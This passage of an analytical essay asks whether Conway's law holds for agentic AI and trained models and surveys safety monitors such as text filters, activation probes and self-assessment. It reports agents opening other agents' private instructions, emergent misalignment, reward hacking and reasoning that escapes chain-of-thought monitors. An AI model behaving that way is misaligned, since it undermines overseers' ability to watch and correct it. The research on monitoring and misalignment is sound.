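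*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of agents as a "partial organizational analogue". Agents divide work and combine their results, as people do. But people in organizations also rely on trust, motivation and tacit knowledge, while an agent's behavior depends on the instructions, files and messages in its context. If a lab's safety and capability teams both use Claude, their agents share a model, but one agent will know about the other's work only if that work appears in its context.

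*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) turns this idea into a testable hypothesis called the Augmented Conway Effect. The paper starts from four networks: which people communicate, how they delegate work to agents, which context the agents' work depends on, and which parts of the software depend on each other or change together. The hypothesis is that delegation and shared context help explain the software's structure even after accounting for communication between people. If so, two teams that never spoke could still be linked through files and records that both teams' agents use.

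### Looking for Conway's law among agents

*Arbiter* (2026) applies Conway's law to the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. Claude Code's instructions for keeping a to-do list contradict those for saving changes to code, and *Arbiter* infers that separate teams added them without checking how they fitted together. That may be right, but the inference relies on Conway's law, so it cannot also be evidence for the law. A single team editing a long document over many months could have introduced the same contradiction.

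Experiments offer better evidence. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which up to 16 agents, all using the same version of Claude, worked on small programming tasks. In one task, each agent held a fragment of a single specification. In another, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps in a chain. The researchers counted two agents as partners if either had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, the average agent had 5.5 partners out of a possible seven on the shared specification and 3.0 on the chain.

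The agents' communication therefore followed the dependencies in their work, which fits the descriptive claim. Causation ran from the task to the organization, as James Thompson proposed, and not in Conway's direction. The design also encouraged this result, because the instructions each agent in the chain received described the step immediately before its own but none of the others.

Talking did not always solve the problem. In an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed over whether to round at each step or once at the end. The agent calculating tax and the agent formatting the invoice each had half of the rule, whereas a single agent handled both steps in the smaller teams. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but did not settle it, because no agent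 was responsible for the interface between the two steps. Like the Windows Vista studies, this result suggests that opening a channel may help less than making someone responsible for both sides.

The agents also found channels the researchers had not intended. In 129 runs, an agent opened another agent's private instructions. When Destefanis and Aste replaced those files with decoys in 244 further runs, agents still opened the decoys in 66 percent of cases. At a lab where agents do much of the work, two teams with no official channel might therefore still exchange information through their agents.

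In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied a situation closer to one where builders cannot communicate. Two agents each wrote half of the methods in a Python class, a unit of code whose methods share the same stored data. They could not exchange messages, and neither could see how the class stored its data. Chacón Sartori ran 51 such tasks, removing detail from the written specification in stages, and used a single agent as a comparison.

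| Specification | One agent: tests passed | Two agents: tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs of methods only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A better specification helped both the single agent and the two agents, but the two agents scored about 30 percentage points lower at every level of specification. This supports the normative claim, since the builders of connected parts did worse when they could not talk, even with a detailed interface. However, the experiment exaggerates the difficulty because Chacón Sartori told one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which are incompatible formats. The single agent had no such instruction and could see how the class stored its data.

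In a follow-up experiment, a third agent combined two halves of a program that other agents had written from the least detailed specification. When the third agent also had the full specification, the combined code passed 88.9 percent of tests, about as many as a single agent's code. A list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference by itself. This result is an argument for partial mirroring, because an agent that understood the whole task could repair the work of two that did not. A safety team would find this hard to copy, because nobody has a full specification of how a trained model works.

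Neither experiment tests Conway's law. Destefanis and Aste measured communication but not the structure of the finished code, and Chacón Sartori measured whether the code worked. A direct test would vary which agents can message each other and then calculate the propagation cost of what they build. Nobody appears to have published one, although agents would suit it well because a researcher can give identical agents the same task hundreds of times and change only who may talk to whom, which was impossible with the builders of GnuCash and MyBooks.

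## Why a trained model does not copy the structure of its teams

In the experiments with coding agents, a person or an agent writes each piece of the program. Engineers choose a language model's layout, data and reward, but they don't write its weights. Training determines which weights handle arithmetic and which handle French. Conway's argument depends on every part of a system having a designer, so it does not apply to the weights, though it still applies to much of the software around them.

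### The step that fails

Conway reasoned that two parts can have a working connection only if the groups that designed them agreed on an interface. Suppose one team at a lab prepares programming exercises for training, and another prepares harmful requests paired with refusals. Each team has built a dataset rather than a region of the network. The training algorithm uses both datasets and adjusts whichever weights would improve the result, so a weight that changes because of a programming exercise may also affect how the model responds to a harmful request. The teams' work now has a technical dependency that they never negotiated and cannot find by opening a file.

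Matsutani and colleagues' version of Conway's law maps each part of a system to the group that built it. No such map exists for the inside of an ordinary neural network, because no group built any particular part and it is often unclear what the parts are. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* points out that Conway's law does not explain what happens when an organization violates it. In ordinary software, the likely result is a missing or faulty connection, whereas training a network can create a connection that works well even though nobody asked for it.

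Two teams writing a program can agree to keep two functions apart and put them in separate files. But if the teams that train a model's programming and refusal behavior agree that their work should not interact, the agreement has no effect on the weights unless someone changes how the model is built or trained.

### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

Engineers ran into this problem well before language models became products. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes it from the experience of people who maintained machine learning systems at Google. Technical debt is the extra work that developers face later because they built software quickly. The paper argues that machine learning adds forms of debt that are hard to detect, because they arise from how the parts of a system affect each other and do not show up in any one piece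 of code.

Its central idea is entanglement. A bank might use a model to predict whether people will repay a loan from their income, age and address. If the bank starts recording income differently, retraining may also change how much weight the model gives to age and address. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply it to inputs, the choice of data, learning settings and nearly every other adjustment an engineer can make.

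In ordinary software, engineers limit such effects with a strict interface, which requires a specification of what each part should do. But they use machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behavior in program logic without relying on data, so they have no complete specification to enforce.

Besides entanglement, which occurs inside a model, Sculley and colleagues describe a problem outside it: undeclared consumers, or systems that use a model's output without its builders' knowledge. These appear easily when a model writes its predictions to files or logs that other teams can read, because engineers under deadline pressure use the most convenient signal available. Any change to the model, even an improvement, is then likely to affect those systems.

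A chain-of-thought monitor could become an undeclared consumer in this way. The model's reasoning goes into a log, and the safety team can run a monitor on that log without the capability team approving it or even knowing about it. The mirroring hypothesis predicts this kind of text-only monitor for teams that do not talk. The teams do not need to talk to set it up, but the capability team then has no reason to consider the monitor when changing the model.

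The paper's example of how an improvement can do harm applies well to monitors. Suppose one model produces a slightly miscalibrated signal, and a second model is trained on that signal. If the first team corrects the errors without telling the second team, the second model gets worse. The usual remedy is for the second team to keep using a frozen copy of the old signal until it has checked the new one. A safety team cannot do this, because its monitor has to watch the model that people are using now. The safety team could ask the capability team to delay a release while it checks the monitor, but the two teams would have to communicate.

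Combining several models does not remove the entanglement either. A group of models often works well because their errors are uncorrelated, so improving one model can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining errors become more like the others'. Similarly, a new monitor with fewer errors overall may miss more misbehavior than the old one if it fails on the same tasks as the model it monitors.

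Sculley and colleagues offer examples and practical advice but do not measure how often these problems occur. The CACE principle is deliberately broad: any change could affect everything else, though the effect may be too small to matter. How far changes spread inside a language model depends on how modular the model is, and researchers have recently begun to measure this.

### How modular trained language models are

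Training does produce some internal division of labor. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues examined six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, contributed to the difference, and listed the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to each task.

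On average, two tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of the neurons on their combined lists, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. When the researchers interfered with the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other areas. The separation was sharpest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning.

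Han and colleagues suggest that these divisions, which nobody designed, arise because separate groups of neurons keep different kinds of computation from interfering with each other. The six models belong to four families from different developers, but the pattern of overlap was similar in all of them. If a model's internal structure copied the structure of its developer's teams, we would expect more variation. This is only indirect evidence, because Han and colleagues did not examine how the developers were organized, and the developers may all have been organized similarly. Still, similar training data and tasks are a simpler explanation for the shared pattern than similar team structures.

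The divisions also have limits, since a model can hold information about a subject without having a separate part for it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons that respond mainly to one academic subject area, such as biomedicine or the humanities. They checked 939,008 neurons in three smaller models and found none in which one area accounted for more than 60 percent of the neuron's activity, the threshold they had set. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject area from the models' activations more than 85 percent of the time.

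The same method gave a very different result for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. About 1 percent of neurons passed the threshold, and switching off the neurons for one language severely damaged the model's performance in that language but barely affected the others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate parts form only where the training data already used separate words and symbols. Chinese text and Python code look nothing alike, while questions about biology and physics share many of the same English words.

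That conclusion is probably too strong, because Han and colleagues found separate neurons for physical and social reasoning even though both kinds of task were in English. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and different ways of choosing neurons. Both studies found a link between math and code, which an organization chart might not suggest. Han and colleagues found that math and code tasks share neurons, and Armstrong and colleagues found that switching off the code neurons reduced scores on math word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points.

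If separate data produces separate parts, an organization could still indirectly influence its model's structure. A lab with one team for Chinese data and another for code might find a matching division in the weights, because the two kinds of data are so different. But a safety team's training examples are mostly ordinary language, like those of many other teams, so there is little reason to expect a distinct safety region that the capability team could avoid disturbing.

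The choice of architecture also has some influence. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) tracked a small model from the start of training and found that two closely related grammar tasks relied on overlapping neurons before the model had learned anything. The overlap came from the architecture and the form of the inputs. The result covers one small model early in its training, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

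### When a narrow change spreads

These studies locate the neurons that matter most for a task in a finished model. A safety team needs to know whether further training on one task will change the model's behavior on others, and locating these neurons does not establish that. The clearest evidence that such training can have this effect comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) changes a model's behavior on subjects far from those in the training data.

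*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the standard example, in which researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappears if the researchers present the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to form an impression of the kind of character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user, and this impression affects its other answers.

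The paper traces the effect to a small set of activation patterns that four unrelated subjects shared and that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehavior from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. The dependency between insecure code and advice about crime therefore existed before fine-tuning.

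Other work makes the size of the effect less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little extra training could reverse it, but most of this apparent reversal vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave in quite different ways. A lab can therefore learn only a limited amount about its own model from tests on another lab's.

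Whether such effects exist matters more for the mirroring hypothesis than their exact size. A team that supplies coding data has no obvious reason to contact the people responsible for the model's conduct in conversation. An engineer filling in a technical dependency matrix would probably leave the cell linking their work empty. The dependency is latent, and experts could not infer it from a drawing, as they could the vibration in the jet engine.

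### A matrix with six parts

An invented example shows how much a few unrecorded dependencies can matter. A model and its monitors have six parts: the reward, the weights, the chain of thought, the output, a filter that reads the output, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The weights depend on the reward, the chain of thought on the weights, and the output on the chain of thought. The safety team attached the filter and the monitor to text that was already available, so the lab's records list no dependencies for either.

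The table shows which parts (rows) depend on which others (columns), directly or through a chain, as in the earlier calculation of propagation cost. An X marks a dependency that follows from the lab's records, including each part's dependency on itself. L and G mark dependencies that are missing from the records.

| | Reward | Weights | Chain of thought | Output | Output filter | Chain-of-thought monitor |
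|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | X | G | G | | | |
| **Weights** | X | X | G | | | |
| **Chain of thought** | X | X | X | | | |
| **Output** | X | X | X | X | | |
| **Output filter** | L | L | L | L | X | |
| **Chain-of-thought monitor** | L | L | L | | | X |

In the records, 12 of the 36 cells are filled, a propagation cost of 33 percent, and both monitors appear completely isolated. The records omit two direct dependencies, the filter's on the output and the monitor's on the chain of thought. Adding them fills the seven cells marked L, because each monitor also depends on everything that shapes the text it reads. The total rises to 19 cells, or 53 percent. A change to the reward could affect all six parts, rather than the four shown in the records.

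Now suppose the lab introduces chain-of-thought grading, so that the reward also depends on the model's chain of thought. The reward, the weights and the chain of thought then form a loop, which fills the three cells marked G. This brings the total to 22 cells, or 61 percent, and a change to any part of the loop could affect all six parts. If the lab used the monitor's verdicts to calculate the reward, the monitor would join the loop, and the total would reach 27 cells, or 75 percent.

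These percentages depend on how we divide the system, so they are not comparable with those for Linux or MyBooks. The matrix treats the weights as a single part, although Han and colleagues found divisions within them. It also shows that a change could have an effect, but not how large the effect would be.

A more serious problem is that the measure cannot detect one of the most important dependencies. A model may work out part of its answer without writing it down, so the output also depends directly on the weights. Adding this dependency does not change the total, because the output already depends on the weights through the chain of thought. But it is crucial for monitoring, because the monitor cannot see reasoning that bypasses the chain of thought. Even a complete list of which parts depend on each other would not show how much of the model's reasoning the monitor can see.

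### Giving each organization its own part of the network

Developers can impose more structure on a network than ordinary training produces. One approach starts from a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Standard training does not make these experts specialize the way a company's departments do. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that the experts in a standard model specialize in surface features of text, such as prepositions. When they kept only the 25 percent of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points.

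They then trained a model with the same architecture but required all the tokens in a document to share a limited pool of experts. This produced groups of experts for subjects such as health and US politics, and keeping only 25 percent of the experts reduced accuracy by about one point. So separating the functions required both a boundary in the architecture and a training process that enforced it.

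FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a shared model designed so that hospitals, publishers and other owners of private data can contribute without handing over the data (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). Each owner trains one expert, and the institute combines the experts afterwards. FlexOlmo is the best counterexample to the claim that a trained model cannot reflect the organizations behind it, because each expert has an identifiable builder.

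The method depends on a shared part that no owner may change. The researchers first train a model on public data and give every owner a copy. Each owner then builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the same piece of the public model. One expert stays frozen, along with the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to each other. The owner trains only the other expert and its routing information. Because every owner's expert is trained to work with the same frozen public expert, the owners' experts also end up compatible with each other.

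The router is a further difficulty because it normally learns to choose among the experts by training on everyone's data together. FlexOlmo instead gives each expert *i* its own list of numbers, *r*<sub>i</sub>, which starts as a summary of its owner's data and is then refined by the owner. The model represents each token as another list, *x*, multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. A higher total means that the expert suits the token better. To combine the experts, the institute just stacks their lists into one table.

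During training, however, each owner's expert competes only against the public expert, not against other owners' experts. The researchers therefore add a small negative number, *b*<sub>i</sub>, to each owner's score. An owner's expert outscores the public expert only if *r*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub> > *r*<sub>pub</sub> · *x*. Removing this adjustment made the combined model slightly worse.

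Shi and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks with four experts, for public text, math, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without training experts to coordinate | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training on public data | 47.8 |
| Joint training, half the data, same computing cost | 46.3 |
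| Joint training, all the data, twice the computing cost | 51.5 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but the average scores rise by less, about 30 percent with four experts and 24 percent in a larger test with eight. The improvement over the best earlier merging method is about 10 percent in both tests. With the same amount of computing, keeping the owners separate reduced performance only slightly, but a model trained jointly on all the data did better with twice as much.

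The separation also held when the researchers removed the expert for news. The model became worse at writing news but stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. This is close to change isolation, and the weights of an ordinary model provide nothing similar.

FlexOlmo supports Conway's reasoning more than it contradicts it. The data owners can work without talking to each other only because the institute designed an interface for all of them and froze it. When the researchers let experts train without that interface, most of the benefit disappeared, as the score of 38.8 shows. Black & Decker's modular power tools similarly required a lot of coordination before the parts could be separate. The researchers also simulated the data owners, so the experiment involved no real organizational boundaries. It shows that learned parts can follow organizational lines when someone arranges it, but not that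 they tend to.

Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, criticize this way of drawing boundaries. They argue that fixed subject areas depend on human judgments about where subjects begin and end, and that they limit the model's flexibility and performance. Their own method gets its boundaries from the data, so its parts would not match any organization's teams.

### A safety expert, and separate teams whose work ends up mixed

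A lab might want to apply the same idea to safety, so that other teams could improve the model without weakening its refusals. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Train Separately, Merge Together* with experts for math, code, tool use and safety. They worked on post-training, the later stages, including reinforcement learning, that teach a model how to behave.

FlexOlmo's method of freezing all the shared layers did not work in this setting. The tool-use expert trained this way scored 20.3 on tool use, barely better than a model without that training. Unfreezing the token input and output layers raised the score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning for math also made no progress until the researchers unfroze more of the shared layers. They trained a separate version of these layers with each expert, then averaged the versions when they combined the experts.

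The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for repeating only the post-training on all the data and 50.5 for also repeating an earlier stage. Its safety score was 94.0, close to the safety expert's 94.6. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and lowered the safety score by only 0.3. The researchers suggest that separation prevents a familiar problem, in which later training on math and code makes a model forget some of its safety training. Their results fit this, although the safety scores after ordinary retraining were only slightly lower, at 92.8 and 90.4.

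The same experiments give a simple example of entanglement. Training the math expert on math data alone lowered the model's safety score from 51.3 to 43.2, even though the original expert stayed frozen beside it. Mixing in general instruction data raised the score to 72.7. A math team that chose between these two datasets based on math results would have changed the model's safety score by almost 30 points without trying to.

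The need to unfreeze shared layers suggests that a monitor may be hard to isolate. Strict separation failed when the researchers fine-tuned the tool-use expert, and they had to unfreeze even more of the shared layers for reinforcement learning, which affects how a model reasons and behaves. A safety expert is also part of the model. It makes refusals more reliable but does not monitor the rest of the model for misbehavior.

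Separate teams can produce a model that has no separate parts. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a language model that several teams improved at the same time, each working on different capabilities. The company then combined the teams' versions by merging their weights. Cohere says that tracking the 500 measures used to guide the final model would have been much less practical in a more centralized organization. The training process matched the company's division into teams, but merging put every team's changes into the same set of weights, so an outsider who inspected only the finished model would have little chance of working out how the company had divided the work.

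### The parts that people still design

The weights are only one part of an AI product. Sculley and colleagues note that learning and prediction code is a tiny fraction of many machine learning systems, and that at least 95 percent of the code in a mature system may only connect general-purpose packages to everything else. People write the software that runs the model and sends its answers to users, the filters that can block an answer, and the pipeline that prepares data and calculates rewards. Because these parts have builders and interfaces, Conway's argument applies to them as it does to other software.

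This code often reflects the structure of the organization. Sculley and colleagues attribute tangled data pipelines and masses of connecting code partly to too much separation between research and engineering. When researchers develop a package on their own, it can look like a black box to the engineers who have to use it, so the engineers write a layer of code around it. The mirroring hypothesis would predict this. The paper recommends putting researchers and engineers on the same team. Its evidence is professional experience, so it can't show how often the separation causes these problems.

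At 18 of the 28 organizations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the team that trained the model also deployed it, typically as a service that the product's code called through a defined interface. An output filter can connect to a model in the same way. The mirroring hypothesis predicts this kind of connection fairly reliably. But the study also found that requirements for a model were rarely specific enough for data scientists to work in isolation. They had to understand the whole product, even when the interface for exchanging data was clear.

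What communication can achieve also depends on whether a part is designed or learned. In the six-part example, the reward uses the chain of thought only if somebody writes code that passes it the text. An engineer can find that code, and the safety team could catch the problem before training starts if it had to review every change to the reward. No line of code creates the monitor's dependency on how the model reasons, so even if the two teams agree to watch for changes in that dependency, they will have to test each new version of the model to detect them.

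## Monitors that read only text and monitors that read the model's internals

If the mirroring hypothesis holds for safety monitors, the monitors that depend most on a model's internals should come from people with the closest ties to its builders. Published monitors roughly fit this pattern. Meta and OpenAI have released text-only monitors for use with any model, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have fitted activation probes to their own models. But communication may explain little of this pattern. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations however often they talk to its builders, and a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model.

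### Text filters for anyone's model

Meta introduced its line of text filters in *Llama Guard* (2023). Each filter is a language model trained to classify both users' requests and another model's answers. Llama Guard 3-8B is built on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights (*RSafe*, 2025). Its policy covers 14 categories of hazard. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists the policy categories of a newer version, Llama Guard 4.

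OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion weights. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes both as reasoning models that classify content according to a policy supplied by the user. *CourtGuard* tested the smaller version by putting a safety policy in its instructions, followed by a user's prompt and another model's response. The smaller version then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. A company can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

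Both filters have complete interface isolation. A company can put either one in front of any developer's model and keep running it after switching models. The main drawback is cost, because every check requires running another language model over the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that a text monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of running that model.

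The available detection figures mostly rank these filters against others. According to *RSafe*, a filter called GuardReasoner-8B beat Llama Guard 3 by an average of 20.84 percent across 13 tests on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard protected a model better than Llama Guard did, but not as well as training the model to check its own answers. That comparison is rough because the researchers used Llama Guard to score the results. A company still has to test a filter on its own model and traffic to learn how much the filter will miss.

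### A separate classifier inside the same company

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also read only text. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, which set out what kinds of content to allow and forbid. To cover a new kind of harm, the company could revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

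Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. Their version of the system refused only 0.073 percent. That version used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to read prompts and an even smaller internal model to read answers.

The people who built this separate monitor worked for Anthropic, which had access to all of Claude's activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain why the company might not want to build the safeguard into Claude itself. Training Claude to classify harmful content could affect its other abilities, make it harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. These are reasons to avoid a technical dependency, and they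 don't suggest that the two groups had trouble communicating.

The same researchers proposed a compromise in which the monitor uses Claude's computation up to a late layer and then branches off. A monitor with one retrained layer added about 4 percent to the cost of running the model and detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25 percent. A simple probe added about 0.1 percent and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 2 percent. Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

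### Putting a probe in front of the text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* turned this idea into a production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, the simplest kind, reads the activations from every layer as Claude processes each token. It averages the scores of recent tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger it. If the average is high enough, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the conversation. The final score combines the two:

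*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. They assume the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate text monitor the size of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

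They compared four systems. The testers tried to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
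|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit was lower cost. If a first monitor costs *C*<sub>1</sub>, a second costs *C*<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share *f* of the traffic, the total cost is *C*<sub>1</sub> + *f* × *C*<sub>2</sub>. In the third system, the small classifier cost a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the larger classifier for everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5 percent, so its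 total is about 0.055 times that cost, roughly an eighth of the third system's.

The evidence that the probe improved security is weaker. Most of the fall in vulnerabilities came earlier, when Anthropic had one text classifier read prompts and answers together. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the third, testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The last system also refused slightly more production traffic than the third.

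The probe did better in a test on about 7,000 recorded conversations. Alone, it outperformed the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe added information that a second text classifier did not. The researchers chose the best weighting for each combination on the same data they used to test it, so the combined results are probably overstated.

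The two components need different work when Anthropic releases a new model. The researchers fitted one probe to Claude Sonnet 4 for the recorded conversations and another to Sonnet 4.5 for production. They used Haiku 4.5 as the base for the larger text classifier when guarding either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. In the published tests, they read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed a prompt and did not check its answers. Cybersecurity experts labeled many of the training prompts. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models that were instructed to classify the same prompts by reading the text.

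| Monitor | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading text | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |

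The simple linear probe averages its scores over the entire prompt. Some prompts were hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so a single harmful request would barely affect the average. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. This let the researchers train it only on shorter prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

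The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a text monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more accurate overall, and the researchers got their lowest error by using the probe for most prompts and Flash for the 8 percent where the probe was least certain. The cost difference is clear, but the accuracy ranking is uncertain because the margins of error were wide.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also has some of the best public evidence of organizational ties. Its acknowledgments describe a collaboration with a group at Google that added probes to the versions of Gemini in public use, and include thanks to the team behind a "helpful-only" version of the model. The probe builders therefore had working relationships with people who ran Gemini and with people who produced a variant of it. The acknowledgments don't show whether anyone who trained the main model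 warned the probe builders about upcoming changes.

### Newer monitors at Reflection AI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Reflection AI described a probe for its own model, Beam, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained it on more than a million labeled passages from conversations with AI agents. Unlike a simple linear probe, the probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects what came before. They compared it with several language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a separate dataset.

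| | Probe on Beam | Kimi K3 reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than the text monitors at finding the harmful part of a conversation, which matters if the system is meant to interrupt the model at the right moment. It was only slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm. It also interrupted ordinary coding sessions more often, although the researchers scored those sessions differently for the text monitors.

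The comparison doesn't show how much the activations helped, because the probe was trained on a large set of cybersecurity examples, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model following written instructions. Anthropic's test on recorded conversations is fairer in this respect, because its probe and text classifiers were trained on similar data. In that test, the probe and the larger text classifier performed about equally well.

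With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6 percent when it ran on a separate, fifth graphics processor and by 4.8 percent when it shared the four that ran Beam. The probe works only with Beam. To adapt it to a new model, the company would have to run that model over about 2.1 billion tokens of training text to collect new activations, fit the probe again and reset its thresholds. It could reuse the labeled conversations, some of which came from other models.

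Anthropic has gone further and used Claude as its own monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the system reuses stored results from when Claude first processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so they don't count any harm that both missed.

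Self-assessment doesn't need to be refitted when Claude changes, because the new Claude is also the new monitor. The people who train Claude are therefore also changing the monitor, whether or not they think of themselves as working on safety. Zhang and colleagues expect its judgments to improve as the models do, but a particular update could still make them worse.

### Employer, access or cost

Mirroring could explain why labs build closely coupled monitors for their own models, but so could access to the weights. Work by the research company Goodfire helps separate these explanations because it studied open models that other companies had trained. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes Goodfire's probes, which detect when a model games a task instead of doing it properly. The probes caught some cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. Alfano and colleagues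 also cite later work by Goodfire on production probes for Kimi K3.

| Monitor | Built by the guarded model's developer | Weights available to the monitor's builder | Reads activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, guarding another company's closed model | No | No | No |
| Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, guarding another company's open model | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
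| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini probes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection AI's probe on Beam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
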